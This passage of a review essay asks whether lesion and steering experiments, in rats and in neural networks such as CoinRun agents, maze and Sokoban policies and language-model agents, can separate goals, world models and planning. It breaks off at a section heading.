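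The model-free learner stores only a number for how much reward pressing has brought. It does not represent pellets, so it lacks both the belief that pressing produces them and the desire for them. A double dissociation between habit and goal-directed action would therefore separate two ways of choosing actions, but it would not separate goals from a world model.

A single system might also produce habits. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014) propose in *Habits as action sequences* that animals join practised actions into longer units. A rat might evaluate "press, then go to the tray" as a whole and no longer evaluate the press by itself. Once the sequence begins, the rat presses even if the food has lost its value. On this account, the press looks like a habit but is a step in a goal-directed sequence.

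Even if there are two systems, the devaluation test measures only the balance between them. *Actions and Habits* describes a theory in which their effects add up. Suppose goal-directed control contributes eight presses a minute and habit two. Spoiling the food removes the eight goal-directed presses, so pressing falls by 80 per cent. The fall would be only 50 per cent if either goal-directed control weakened to two presses or habit strengthened to eight. De Wit and colleagues raise this problem for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose failures on devaluation tests may reflect weak goal-directed control rather than strong habits.

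The total rate of pressing before devaluation should distinguish the two explanations, since it is four presses a minute under the first and 16 under the second. But neither of Killcross and Coutureau's lesions detectably changed the rate of pressing in training. If each lesion removed one of two contributions, whatever remained must have made up the difference, so simple addition probably doesn't fully explain the rate.

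Later work also suggests that animals can move in and out of habit, rather than reaching it as a fixed state through practice. In *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions*, undamaged mice pressed a lever habitually in a chamber where rewards depended on elapsed time, and in a goal-directed way in one where rewards depended on the number of presses. Mice with damage to the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, were habitual in both. Other experiments turned a rat's habit back into a goal-directed action by pairing it with a surprising reward. These findings fit either two systems that compete from moment to moment or one system that uses its knowledge only some of the time.

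### Failed attempts to create habits in people

If practice shifts control from goals to habits, long training should make people insensitive to the value of an outcome. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had trained for three days kept pressing a key for a snack they had already eaten their fill of, while people who had trained for one day pressed less.

De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits through longer training and failed each time. Two attempts used Tricomi's task. In another, students practiced pressing a pedal to avoid an electric shock, with either 2 or 33 trials for each warning signal. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students with more practice were no more likely than the others to keep responding to the signal that had warned of a shock to that wrist.

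Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, used money instead of snacks and, after training, made one outcome cost money. Of the 55 people who trained for one day, 31 clearly adjusted their pressing, as did 40 of the 52 who trained for three days, so longer training hadn't made people less flexible. People who kept pressing for the devalued outcome also tended to rate it as less unpleasant, and some had misunderstood the instructions. In data from two earlier studies with snacks, habit-like pressing was likewise more common when the snack had kept more of its appeal. Some apparent habits may therefore have been goal-directed, because the researchers had failed to remove the goal.

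Contingency degradation has been no better at revealing habits in people. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) gave 50 students four times as much practice with one signal as with another. They then changed Δ*P* from 0.6 to −0.3, so that not responding earned more than responding. Response rates fell from 0.90 to 0.38 per second for the heavily practised signal and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. They found no effect of extra practice in this experiment or in two others.

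People may form habits but override them when they have time to think. Some experiments have found habitual responses only when people had to answer very quickly, but *Does time pressure reveal habits?* reports that two tests gave different results under time pressure. Rats do not always form habits either. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many studies found that actions were still sensitive to value after extensive training.

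These failures matter more for the habit half of the double dissociation than for the goal-directed half, because a lesion can show that an area is needed for habits only if undamaged animals form habits under the same conditions. The goal-directed half also has some support in people. *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) discusses six patients with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex, who were worse at adjusting their behaviour to a changed goal than both healthy people and patients with temporal lobe damage.

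### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson divide desire into "liking", the pleasure of a reward, and "wanting", the pull that the reward or a signal for it has on an animal. They measure liking by watching the animal's face. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do.

In 1998 Berridge and Robinson reported on rats that had lost up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the striatum, including a lower part called the nucleus accumbens. Such rats stop eating and can starve with food in front of them. Yet the rats showed normal pleasure reactions when the researchers put sugar solution into their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste that was followed by illness.

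Raising dopamine, by contrast, increased wanting. In 2003 Susana Peciña, Berridge and others tested mutant mice whose receiving cells had about 70 per cent more dopamine available than normal. The mice ran more directly to a sweet reward and paused less on the way, but they showed no greater pleasure than normal mice when they tasted it.

In both cases wanting changes while liking stays the same, so together they show a single dissociation, with wanting changed in opposite directions. A double dissociation also needs something that changes liking without changing wanting, and the evidence for that is weaker. Opioid drugs injected into a small part of the nucleus accumbens increase pleasure reactions, but they also make rats eat more. Berridge and Robinson found that a sedative increased liking even in rats without dopamine. This is closer to what is needed, but drugs of this kind also make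 undamaged rats eat more.

Rats with severe dopamine loss also move poorly, so they might be unable to act on what they want. The mutant mice are evidence against this as a complete explanation, and so is work by John Salamone and colleagues on rats with less extensive dopamine loss. These rats tended to choose a small, easily reached portion of food over a larger one behind a barrier. When there was no other food, they climbed the barrier, so they could still do the work but were less willing to.

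Wanting in this sense differs from Dickinson's desire because a signal can draw an animal toward food without any belief about what its actions will achieve, as the light did with the pigeon. Dopamine also has other jobs, including the role in habit formation that Faure and colleagues found. The evidence therefore supports separating pursuit from pleasure, but it does not show that dopamine is the brain chemical that supplies goals.

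### Separating goals from a world model

To separate goals from a world model, researchers need lesions that affect belief and desire differently. A devaluation test alone cannot reveal such lesions, because a rat needs both belief and desire to pass it. Two sets of experiments that also used contingency tests come closer to separating the two.

| Damage | Notices when pressing no longer matters | Presses less for the spoiled food only |
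|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal structures | No | Yes |
| Core of the nucleus accumbens | Yes | No |

Molinero and colleagues cite the first pattern. Laura Corbit, Janice Muir and Bernard Balleine reported the second pattern in 2001. Their rats had learned to press one lever for pellets and another for sugar solution. After eating their fill of one food, rats with damage to the accumbens core pressed both levers less, although they could still tell the foods apart.

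This is better evidence for splitting agency than the contrast between goals and habits, but neither group lost a whole component. The rats in the top row held back from the right lever, so they must still have known which food it produced. They had lost one part of a world model, the ability to detect that a press made no difference. The rats in the bottom row still pressed less when they were full, so the value of food still affected them, but they could no longer apply a particular food's value to a particular action.

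The belief test may involve more than one ability. Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, found that rats with medial prefrontal damage could learn to stop pressing when a press prevented food, but did not reduce their pressing normally when food arrived whether or not they pressed. Two researchers who each used only one of these changes would reach different conclusions about whether the rats understood what pressing did.

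Even so, these results count against the strong version of the coupling argument, that damage to any component immediately impairs the others. They provide much less evidence about planning, because pressing a lever is a single step, and a rat that could not plan at all might pass both of Dickinson's tests. To separate planning from goals, researchers would need at least a task with several routes to different foods.

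## What counts as a lesion in a neural network

Killcross and Coutureau could destroy only adjacent tissue, because a toxin spreads outward from the needle. In an artificial network, a researcher can silence one neuron (a single number in the network's internal activity), a scattered group of neurons, or a pattern of activity across all of them. Two researchers who damage the same network in different ways may therefore disagree about whether two abilities are separate in it.

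Suppose a tiny network keeps the strength of a goal, *g*, and the length of a plan, *p*, in two neurons. It could store them in at least three ways:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | To remove *g* and keep *p* | To remove *p* and keep *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* | *p* | Silence neuron 1 | Silence neuron 2 |
| *g* + *p* | *g* − *p* | Subtract the average of the two from each | Replace both with their average |
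| *g* + *p* | *p* | Set neuron 1 equal to neuron 2 | Subtract neuron 2 from both |

Every version contains the same two quantities, and in each version some lesion separates them cleanly. But the results of silencing single neurons depend on how the network stores the quantities. In the top row, silencing single neurons produces a double dissociation. In the middle row, the network stores *g* + *p* and *g* − *p*, so silencing either neuron garbles both quantities and there is no dissociation. In the bottom row, it stores *g* + *p* and *p*, so silencing neuron 1 spoils only *g* while silencing neuron 2 spoils both, which is a single dissociation.

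Coltheart conceded that injuries cannot separate modules that are each spread across the whole brain. But in an artificial network, a researcher who knows which directions correspond to one such component can remove it and leave another that uses all the same neurons.

### Three levels of modularity

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn these possibilities into three nested levels. They multiply the network's activity **h** by a matrix *Q* and divide the result into blocks:

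*Q***h** = [block for task A, block for task B, everything else].

The levels differ in what *Q* may do:

- **Unit-level modularity:** *Q* may only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- **Orthogonal modularity:** *Q* may also rotate the activity, which keeps all lengths and angles the same.
- **Linear modularity:** *Q* may also stretch and slant the activity, within a limit, as long as the change can be undone.

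To ablate a block, they apply *Q* at each moment while the network is working, set the block to zero, reverse *Q* and let the network continue. They then compute a double dissociation index:

DDI = max[ min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0 ].

Ablating task 1's own block lowers its accuracy by Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, the intended loss, and ablating the other task's block lowers it by Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, the collateral loss. The index is the smaller of the two tasks' intended losses minus the larger of their collateral losses. A positive index implies a crossover, because each task must lose more accuracy when its own block is ablated than when the other task's block is.

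For example, ten networks judged either the motion or the colour of a display, depending on a cue. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Block removed | Motion task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the collateral losses are 2.6 and 3.6. These averages give an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Each task has two possible answers, so random guessing is right half the time and the index could hardly exceed 0.37 here. That makes 0.28 a strong result, even though Saha and colleagues describe an index near 1 as a perfect dissociation. The bottom row shows that both tasks also rely on activity outside the two blocks, which fits Stone and Davies's point that doubly dissociated tasks may share most of their components.

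Only the general linear maps produced this dissociation. Sets of neurons and rotated subspaces scored close to zero, whatever their size. The researchers also found the single direction in the activity that best predicted the strength of the motion, and another for the colour. Each direction accounted for about three quarters of the variation, so a probe would have succeeded, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

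Their main comparison used networks of 256 neurons, each trained on 11 tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. Some networks had "softplus" neurons, whose output is never negative, and others had "tanh" neurons, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues had concluded that tanh networks lack modular structure, because few of their neurons specialise in one task.

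| What the ablation removes | Index, softplus network | Index, tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces from a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better set of neurons raised the tanh network's index only to 0.08. The index should rise somewhat down each column, because each level includes the one above it and each search starts from an earlier result. The jump from 0.00 to 0.37 is much harder to explain this way. It means that Yang's group was right about the neurons of tanh networks but wrong to infer that the two tasks had no separable parts.

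### Could the search create the split?

Saha and colleagues trained *Q* so that the activity in each block would be enough for its own task. For 256 neurons, *Q* contains 65,536 numbers. A search with that much freedom might create two blocks that dissociate, even in a network with no such division.

Testing on new trials answers part of this worry. The researchers measured accuracy on 500 trials per task that the search had not used, so the blocks cannot merely reflect accidents in the training examples. To find out whether flexibility alone could produce a dissociation, they ran two further controls on the motion and colour networks:

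| Map | Average index |
|---|---|
| Found by the normal search | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same amount of stretching | 0.0009 |
| Found by the same search after shuffling the correct answers | 0.010 |

The shuffled control is a weak test because shuffling the answers leaves nothing in the activity that can predict them, so the search has nothing to find. A harder test is whether the search would split two tasks that share a computation. The researchers ran this test on the task of reporting the stronger stimulus, pairing it first with a version that added a delay and then with one that added a distracting input. Even with the most favourable settings, the index never exceeded 0.052.

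This is the best evidence that the search does not produce spurious splits, but it also shows that the index can miss a real one. The delayed task needs everything the simple task needs, plus a memory, so no lesion could impair the simple task alone. The index would therefore be zero even if the memory were perfectly separable and removing it impaired only the delayed task. Likewise, if planning required everything that having a goal requires, plus something more, a low index would not show that the two were one component.

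The controls also don't show how many other ways the same network could be split. Researchers search only for the two tasks they name, and a different pair might separate equally well. Saha and colleagues extended the approach to vision and language models and found subspaces for the content and style of images and for the grammar and meaning of sentences. In these models, they checked which images or sentences lay close together in each subspace but did not remove anything, so the results are not yet evidence from lesions.

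### Language and reasoning in large models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, lesioned six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. None of these domains is a component of agency, but the experiment is a good trial of the method on large models.

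They wrote each problem in two versions with different correct answers. "The keys on the table", for example, should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". They then scored every neuron in the models' feed-forward layers, which process the activity for each word separately:

importance = (activity on the original − activity on the altered version) × (effect on the answer of a small change in the neuron).

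For each task, they selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, about 1,300 to 2,500 in each model. They then ran the model on a problem from a different task, but gave those neurons the activity they would have had on the altered version of that problem.

| Neurons selected from | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
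| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The models' writing showed the same crossover as these averages. Lesioning language neurons caused grammatical errors but left the models' reasoning mostly unchanged, whereas lesioning physical-reasoning neurons led the models to wrong conclusions but left their grammar intact.

Han and colleagues chose the four domains in advance, but grouping the tasks automatically by shared neurons largely recovered the same four. The older model GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else. Shared vocabulary within each domain therefore probably doesn't explain the finer divisions.

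The way the researchers chose neurons limits the conclusion. A neuron that responds equally to "key" and "keys" gets a score of zero, even if the model badly needs it to read the sentence. The method therefore misses any machinery that every task uses in the same way. The researchers got similar results whether they set the selected neurons to zero or to their average activity, but in both cases they had selected the neurons by contrast. The table shows that the information that decides between answers passes through different neurons in different domains, but the domains may still share much else.

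Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found less clear-cut results in five models of two to eight billion parameters. They compared five tasks about the form of language, such as making verbs agree, with five that used language for something else, such as recalling facts or keeping track of objects. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that preserves at least 85 per cent of the model's performance when all other connections carry activity from an altered input. A circuit also has to be sufficient for the task, while a lesion tests only whether a part is necessary.

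If language had its own system, circuits for form should overlap heavily with one another. Their median overlap was only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.11 between a form circuit and a circuit from the other group. Hanna and colleagues then tried running one task on another task's circuit and measured

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on altered input) ÷ (full model's score − score on altered input).

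The two groups of tasks did separate by this measure. The median was 0.11 between different form tasks and 0.14 between different tasks in the other group, but only 0.01 or 0.05 from one group to the other. Models that look undivided when researchers count shared connections can therefore look divided when researchers test what each circuit can do.

The choice of tasks may explain some of the difference from Han and colleagues, whose eight language tasks included three close variants of agreement between words like "this" and the nouns that follow. Such near-duplicates raise the average effect within a domain. In Hanna and colleagues' own data, naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country overlapped by 0.43. The two groups also studied models of different sizes, and one mainly compared neurons while the other mainly compared connections.

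Lesions chosen without regard to function separate abilities much less. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed parameters in five models of about one billion parameters, either in the feed-forward layers or in the attention layers, which carry information between words. Another language model checked the output for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4 per cent of responses after feed-forward lesions and 56.8 per cent after attention lesions. Feed-forward lesions produced relatively more vague and off-topic text, while attention lesions produced relatively more trouble with fluency and the sounds of words. The difference was reliable, but only the mix of symptoms shifted, which is far from a double dissociation.

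### The old assumptions in a new setting

Universality holds among damaged copies of one network but is less certain between different networks. Han and colleagues found that their lesions had similar effects across six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.59. Universality fails badly between models and people. Roll and colleagues scored lesioned models' responses and 6,000 samples of human speech, most from people with aphasia, for the same symptoms. Failure to find a word appeared in 22.2 per cent of the human samples but 0.3 per cent of the models' responses, while repetitive loops appeared in 10.9 per cent of the human samples and 43.4 per cent of the models' responses.

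Researchers can also repeat the damage and vary its severity, as Plaut did in much smaller networks. Roll and colleagues zeroed 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the parameters in a chosen part, and repeated some lesions with a different random selection. Varying the severity lets researchers check directly for a resource artefact.

Subtractivity is harder to defend, because the rest of the network still receives a signal from a neuron that has been set to zero. If the neuron's activity normally stays between 4 and 6, later layers never received a zero from it in training and may respond unpredictably. A drop in performance could then mean that the neuron was important, or only that its output was outside the normal range.

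Hanna and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier claim that language models contain a "language network". Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues had selected the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, and found that zeroing them harmed performance. But a few neurons in these models are up to 20 times more active than others in the same layer. Their activity can easily differ greatly between sentences and non-words, and disturbing them severely harms almost everything the model does.

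Researchers can replace a neuron's activity with its average instead of zero, though the average can also be unnatural for a particular sentence. Roll and colleagues got similar results when they replaced parameters with their average. Activity copied from another input is closer to the network's normal activity, but it adds different information as well as removing the original.

Other parts of the network may also compensate for the damage. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) cites evidence that later layers change their behaviour when researchers ablate an attention layer, which makes that layer seem less important than it was. Redundancy can look the same. Suppose a network answers "yes" if the sum of two parts is positive and "no" if it is negative. On one input each part contributes −0.5, and on another each contributes +1. Removing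 either part leaves both answers unchanged, even though the other part contributes the same amount as before.

| Change on the first input | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | No |
| Ablate one part | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | No |
| Give one part its activity from the second input | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Yes |

Ablation suggests that neither part matters, while swapping suggests that either part alone controls the answer. Khemais proves that the two methods measure different quantities. Ablation depends on how much a part contributes to the present input, and swapping depends on how much that contribution differs between the two inputs. A small value of one doesn't rule out a large value of the other. An ability that survives an ablation may therefore still depend on the missing part in the ordinary sense, so researchers need to ablate the suspected backups together. Roll and colleagues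 found no detectable symptoms after damaging any single layer of a seven-billion-parameter model, but symptoms appeared when they damaged several layers at once.

Damage may also spread, so a lesion can be larger than the researcher describes. Khemais shows that ablating part of an attention layer generally changes the output of the feed-forward layer after it, even though the ablation doesn't alter that layer directly.

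### Doses and directions in steering

Steering adds a vector to the activity, so it is not subtractive. Khemais cites work showing that a swap within a subspace can change a model's behaviour through a direction that the undisturbed model does not use, and a steering vector might do the same. If adding one made a model pursue a different outcome, this would show that the vector can redirect the model, but not that the model normally stores its goal in that direction.

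The size of a steering vector is also a poor guide to the dose. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) either rotated the internal vectors of the language model Pythia-410M without changing their length or rescaled them without changing their direction. They matched the two changes by how far each moved the vector's tip. For example, rotating a vector of length 20 by about 14 degrees moves its tip by 5, as does changing its length by a quarter. They applied both changes to the same vectors in the same layers.

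| Change, moving each vector's tip by 5 | Rise in word-prediction error (from 4.1) | Accuracy at verb agreement (89.5% when intact) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 3.76 | 87.9% |
| Rescaling | 0.70 | 69.1% |

This is a crossover, although the researchers removed no part of the model. A vector's direction and length can change separately without being separate parts, as can temperature and quantity of heat. The result also depends on the model's design. In another model, TinyLlama, rescaling by small amounts did about five times more damage to word prediction than rotation, the reverse of the result in Pythia.

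The rotations and rescalings started at matched doses, but by the last layer the rotations had grown to a distance of 123.8 and the rescalings to 38.9, so some of the difference in prediction error may reflect a larger disturbance. Most steering vectors both rotate and rescale the activity they are added to, in proportions that depend on their direction. Two vectors of equal length, one meant to change a goal and the other a plan, could therefore disturb the network by very different amounts. Researchers who compare them should measure the disturbance in later layers as well as where they add the vectors.

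## Ablation and steering tests on goals, values and planning in AI models

The invented agent in the simulated town had a straying copy, which took short routes to the wrong place, and a meandering copy, which took long routes to the right place. None of the experiments below produced both kinds of copy from one real network, but several produced one kind.

### Skill with the wrong goal

The earliest evidence came from changing a network's surroundings rather than the network. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They call it goal misgeneralization when a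 network keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. In another game, a network rewarded for reaching a yellow line went for a yellow gem rather than a red line in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

CoinRun supplies one half of a double dissociation, since the network kept its skill but pursued a goal that was wrong by the designers' standard. The coin had always been at the end of the level in training, so the network hadn't lost a goal it once had. Comparing networks with different training is more informative. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, networks became much more likely to pursue it. The researchers also measured skill separately by recording how often the character died or got stuck. The other half of the dissociation, a change to training that harms skill but leaves the goal unchanged,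 is missing.

Their test for goal-directed behaviour might not recognise that half. They used Orseau and colleagues' method to compare "agent" and "device" explanations of paths through a small grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. A path that got stuck after the starting point moved had a probability of 0.07. The second path came from a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random everywhere else, so "device" was a fair description. But an agent that still had the goal and could no longer find the way might look much the same.

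CoinRun also gave an early sign that a network's choices can diverge from its evaluations. Each network had an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times, leaving the area where the critic's estimates were highest.

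Later work mostly tried to prevent the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun result and found that networks trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could pursue coins placed anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. If the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, a network that always runs to the end loses only 0.1 per cent of the possible reward on average, so ordinary training hardly penalises it. But its regret, the gap between its reward and the best possible, is very large in that level. An idealised form of training that minimises the worst regret provably avoids the wrong goal, while practical versions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

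### A maze network steered away from its cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the internal workings of another of Langosco and colleagues' networks. This network had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner, depending partly on how far away the cheese was.

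About halfway through the network, 11 of its 128 channels tracked the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activity that roughly matches positions in the maze. The researchers replaced the activity in those 11 channels with activity from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at a key junction in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 activity values at that stage often sent the network to a spot the researchers had chosen.

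They also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activity for a maze without cheese from its activity for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, though adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top right corner worked only when they added it. When they combined the two interventions, each still had its own effect.

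These experiments provide the same half of a double dissociation as CoinRun, this time by intervening on a single network. The interventions changed the network's destination, but it could still find its way through the corridors. The experiments didn't include a lesion that impaired its route-finding without changing its destination.

It is also unclear whether the interventions changed a goal or a belief. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from detecting cheese at that position. A mouse that cannot see the cheese may still want it. Similarly, a network that heads for a false cheese signal may have the same goal as before but a mistaken belief about where the cheese is. To show a change of goal, researchers would need evidence that the network still registered where the cheese was but no longer pursued it, much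 as a rat in a devaluation test still knows which lever produces the pellets.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

The other half of the double dissociation requires an intervention on planning. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in model of how boxes move. They trained probes to read, for each square, the direction in which the network would next step onto it or push a box off it. Together, the readings formed a plan, which improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

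The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. They added a probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and its vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates with these vectors and with random vectors of similar size.

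| Layer | Player's route: plan vectors | Player's route: random | Box's route: plan vectors | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This experiment is a well-designed half of a double dissociation, because each success required the plan to change while the goal stayed the same. To supply the other half, the researchers would have had to make the same network push boxes towards something other than the targets, along equally efficient routes.

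Other work has traced the plan to particular channels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan that predicted moves about 50 steps ahead. In a follow-up, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, identified 59 "path channels" that hold future moves and 37 other channels. They erased what each group had carried over from earlier steps:

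| Channels ablated | Fall in the rate of solved levels |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row rules out the larger number of path channels as the only reason they matter more. But the researchers recorded a single score, and a network that no longer pursued the targets would also solve fewer levels. The small fall in the bottom row doesn't show that the network hardly needs its record of where the targets are, because the ablation let each channel recalculate its activity from the current screen, where the targets are always visible.

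Goals and plans may be hard to separate in this network. Positive activity spreads through the path channels from the targets and boxes, and negative activity spreads back from obstacles and cancels bad routes. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this activity therefore works partly as a plan and partly as an estimate of how good each move is. They could still improve planning separately. They multiplied the strength of the path-extending connections by 1.4, which got the network to solve a 40-by-40 level after training only on 10-by-10 ones.

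They also found that editing the channels for the player's movement changed the player's next move as intended in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for steering along a probe's vectors. The probe had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, a problem that also affects language models.

### Values that a model represents but does not use

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked why language model agents often repeat moves that make no progress. A model might fail to identify the best move, or identify it but not act on it. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B on two tasks.

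In the first, the model had 24 steps to cross a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles. At each step it received a list of the cells it had discovered so far. The researchers defined the value of an action *a* as

*V*(*s*, *a*) = −*d*(*s*ₐ, *g*),

where *s*ₐ is the position after the action, *g* is the goal, and *d* is the length of the shortest path between them on the known map, counting undiscovered cells as free. If moving right leaves three steps and moving up leaves five, the values are −3 and −5. A linear probe learned to read the values of all four moves from the model's activity just before it answered.

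In the second task, WebShop, the model had to buy a product that matched an instruction, using a simulated shopping site, for a reward between 0 and 1. Nobody can calculate the exact value of clicking on a product, so the researchers estimated it by letting the model continue 40 times from each click and averaging the rewards. They then trained a probe to tell which of two products had the higher average, again from the model's activity before it chose.

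The table shows how often the model's choice and the probe's ranking were right in the same state.

| Task and model | Both right | Only the choice right | Only the probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 1.8% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 0.2% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 8.3% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
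| Shopping, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 9.5% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

Luo and colleagues call the pattern in the fourth column value-policy dissociation. In these cases the choice is bad even though information about value is present, which is one half of a double dissociation. The grid contains almost no cases of the other half, a good choice without that information. But the probe was wrong in at most 2.1 per cent of states, so few such cases could have appeared. Their rarity therefore doesn't show that good choices depend on the value that the probe decodes.

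Judging by the shopping figures, whether a model chooses correctly may have little to do with whether the probe is right. Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly in 48.7 per cent of states, and the probe was right in 84.3 per cent. If the two were unrelated, both would be right in about 41 per cent of states, and both were right in 40.4 per cent. The other two models give similar results. However, the researchers kept only states in which the model picked different products when sampled repeatedly, so value might matter more in clearer decisions.

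If the models fail to use a value they already have, strengthening it should improve their choices. The researchers first steered along the direction the probe used to read value, and this had little consistent effect. That could happen if a model holds two copies of an action's value and only the second affects its choice. If the probe had learned to read the first copy, adding to that copy would raise the probe's reading without changing the choice.

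Their alternative, Natural Value Transport, starts from how the model's activity changes when value changes. For many pairs of cases, they recorded the difference in value, Δ**v**, and the difference in activity, Δ**h**. They then found the matrix *B* that minimises

sum over all pairs of *w* · ‖Δ**h** − *B*Δ**v**‖² + λ‖*B*‖²,

where *w* is the weight of each pair and λ discourages large entries in *B*. To raise the value of an action, they added *B* times the desired change to the activity. In the simple case, *B* would raise both copies, including the one that affects the choice. In the real models, this shifted preferences more consistently than the probe's direction, mostly in later layers. Random vectors of the same size did not have the same effect, and neither did scrambled versions of *B*.

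The researchers combined the two methods into a controller. The probe picked the better action, and the learned vector pushed the model towards it.

| Task and model | Before steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B (success rate) | 0.140 | 0.300 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B (success rate) | 0.580 | 0.640 |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B (success rate) | 0.590 | 0.680 |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5-7B (average reward) | 0.473 | 0.501 |
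| Shopping, GPT-OSS-20B (average reward) | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5-32B (average reward) | 0.358 | 0.452 |

Luo and colleagues also measured the rate of invalid actions, which they had not meant to change. In the shopping task it rose from 0 to 1 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, but fell from 9.7 to 6.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B. In the grid it stayed close to zero, partly because they replaced moves into known obstacles with valid ones.

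The improvement shows that the learned vectors can influence choices, but not that the models have a working component for value. The controller's probe had learned from correct distances or sampled rewards, so some of its skill came from outside the model. The vectors may also carry more than value. In the grid, the researchers made them by marking a cell as blocked in one prompt and free in another, which changes the model's map as well as the value of its moves. A readable value counts as a component only if removing it makes choices worse and leaves the map intact, and the study didn't test this.

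### When a poor map looks like a weak goal

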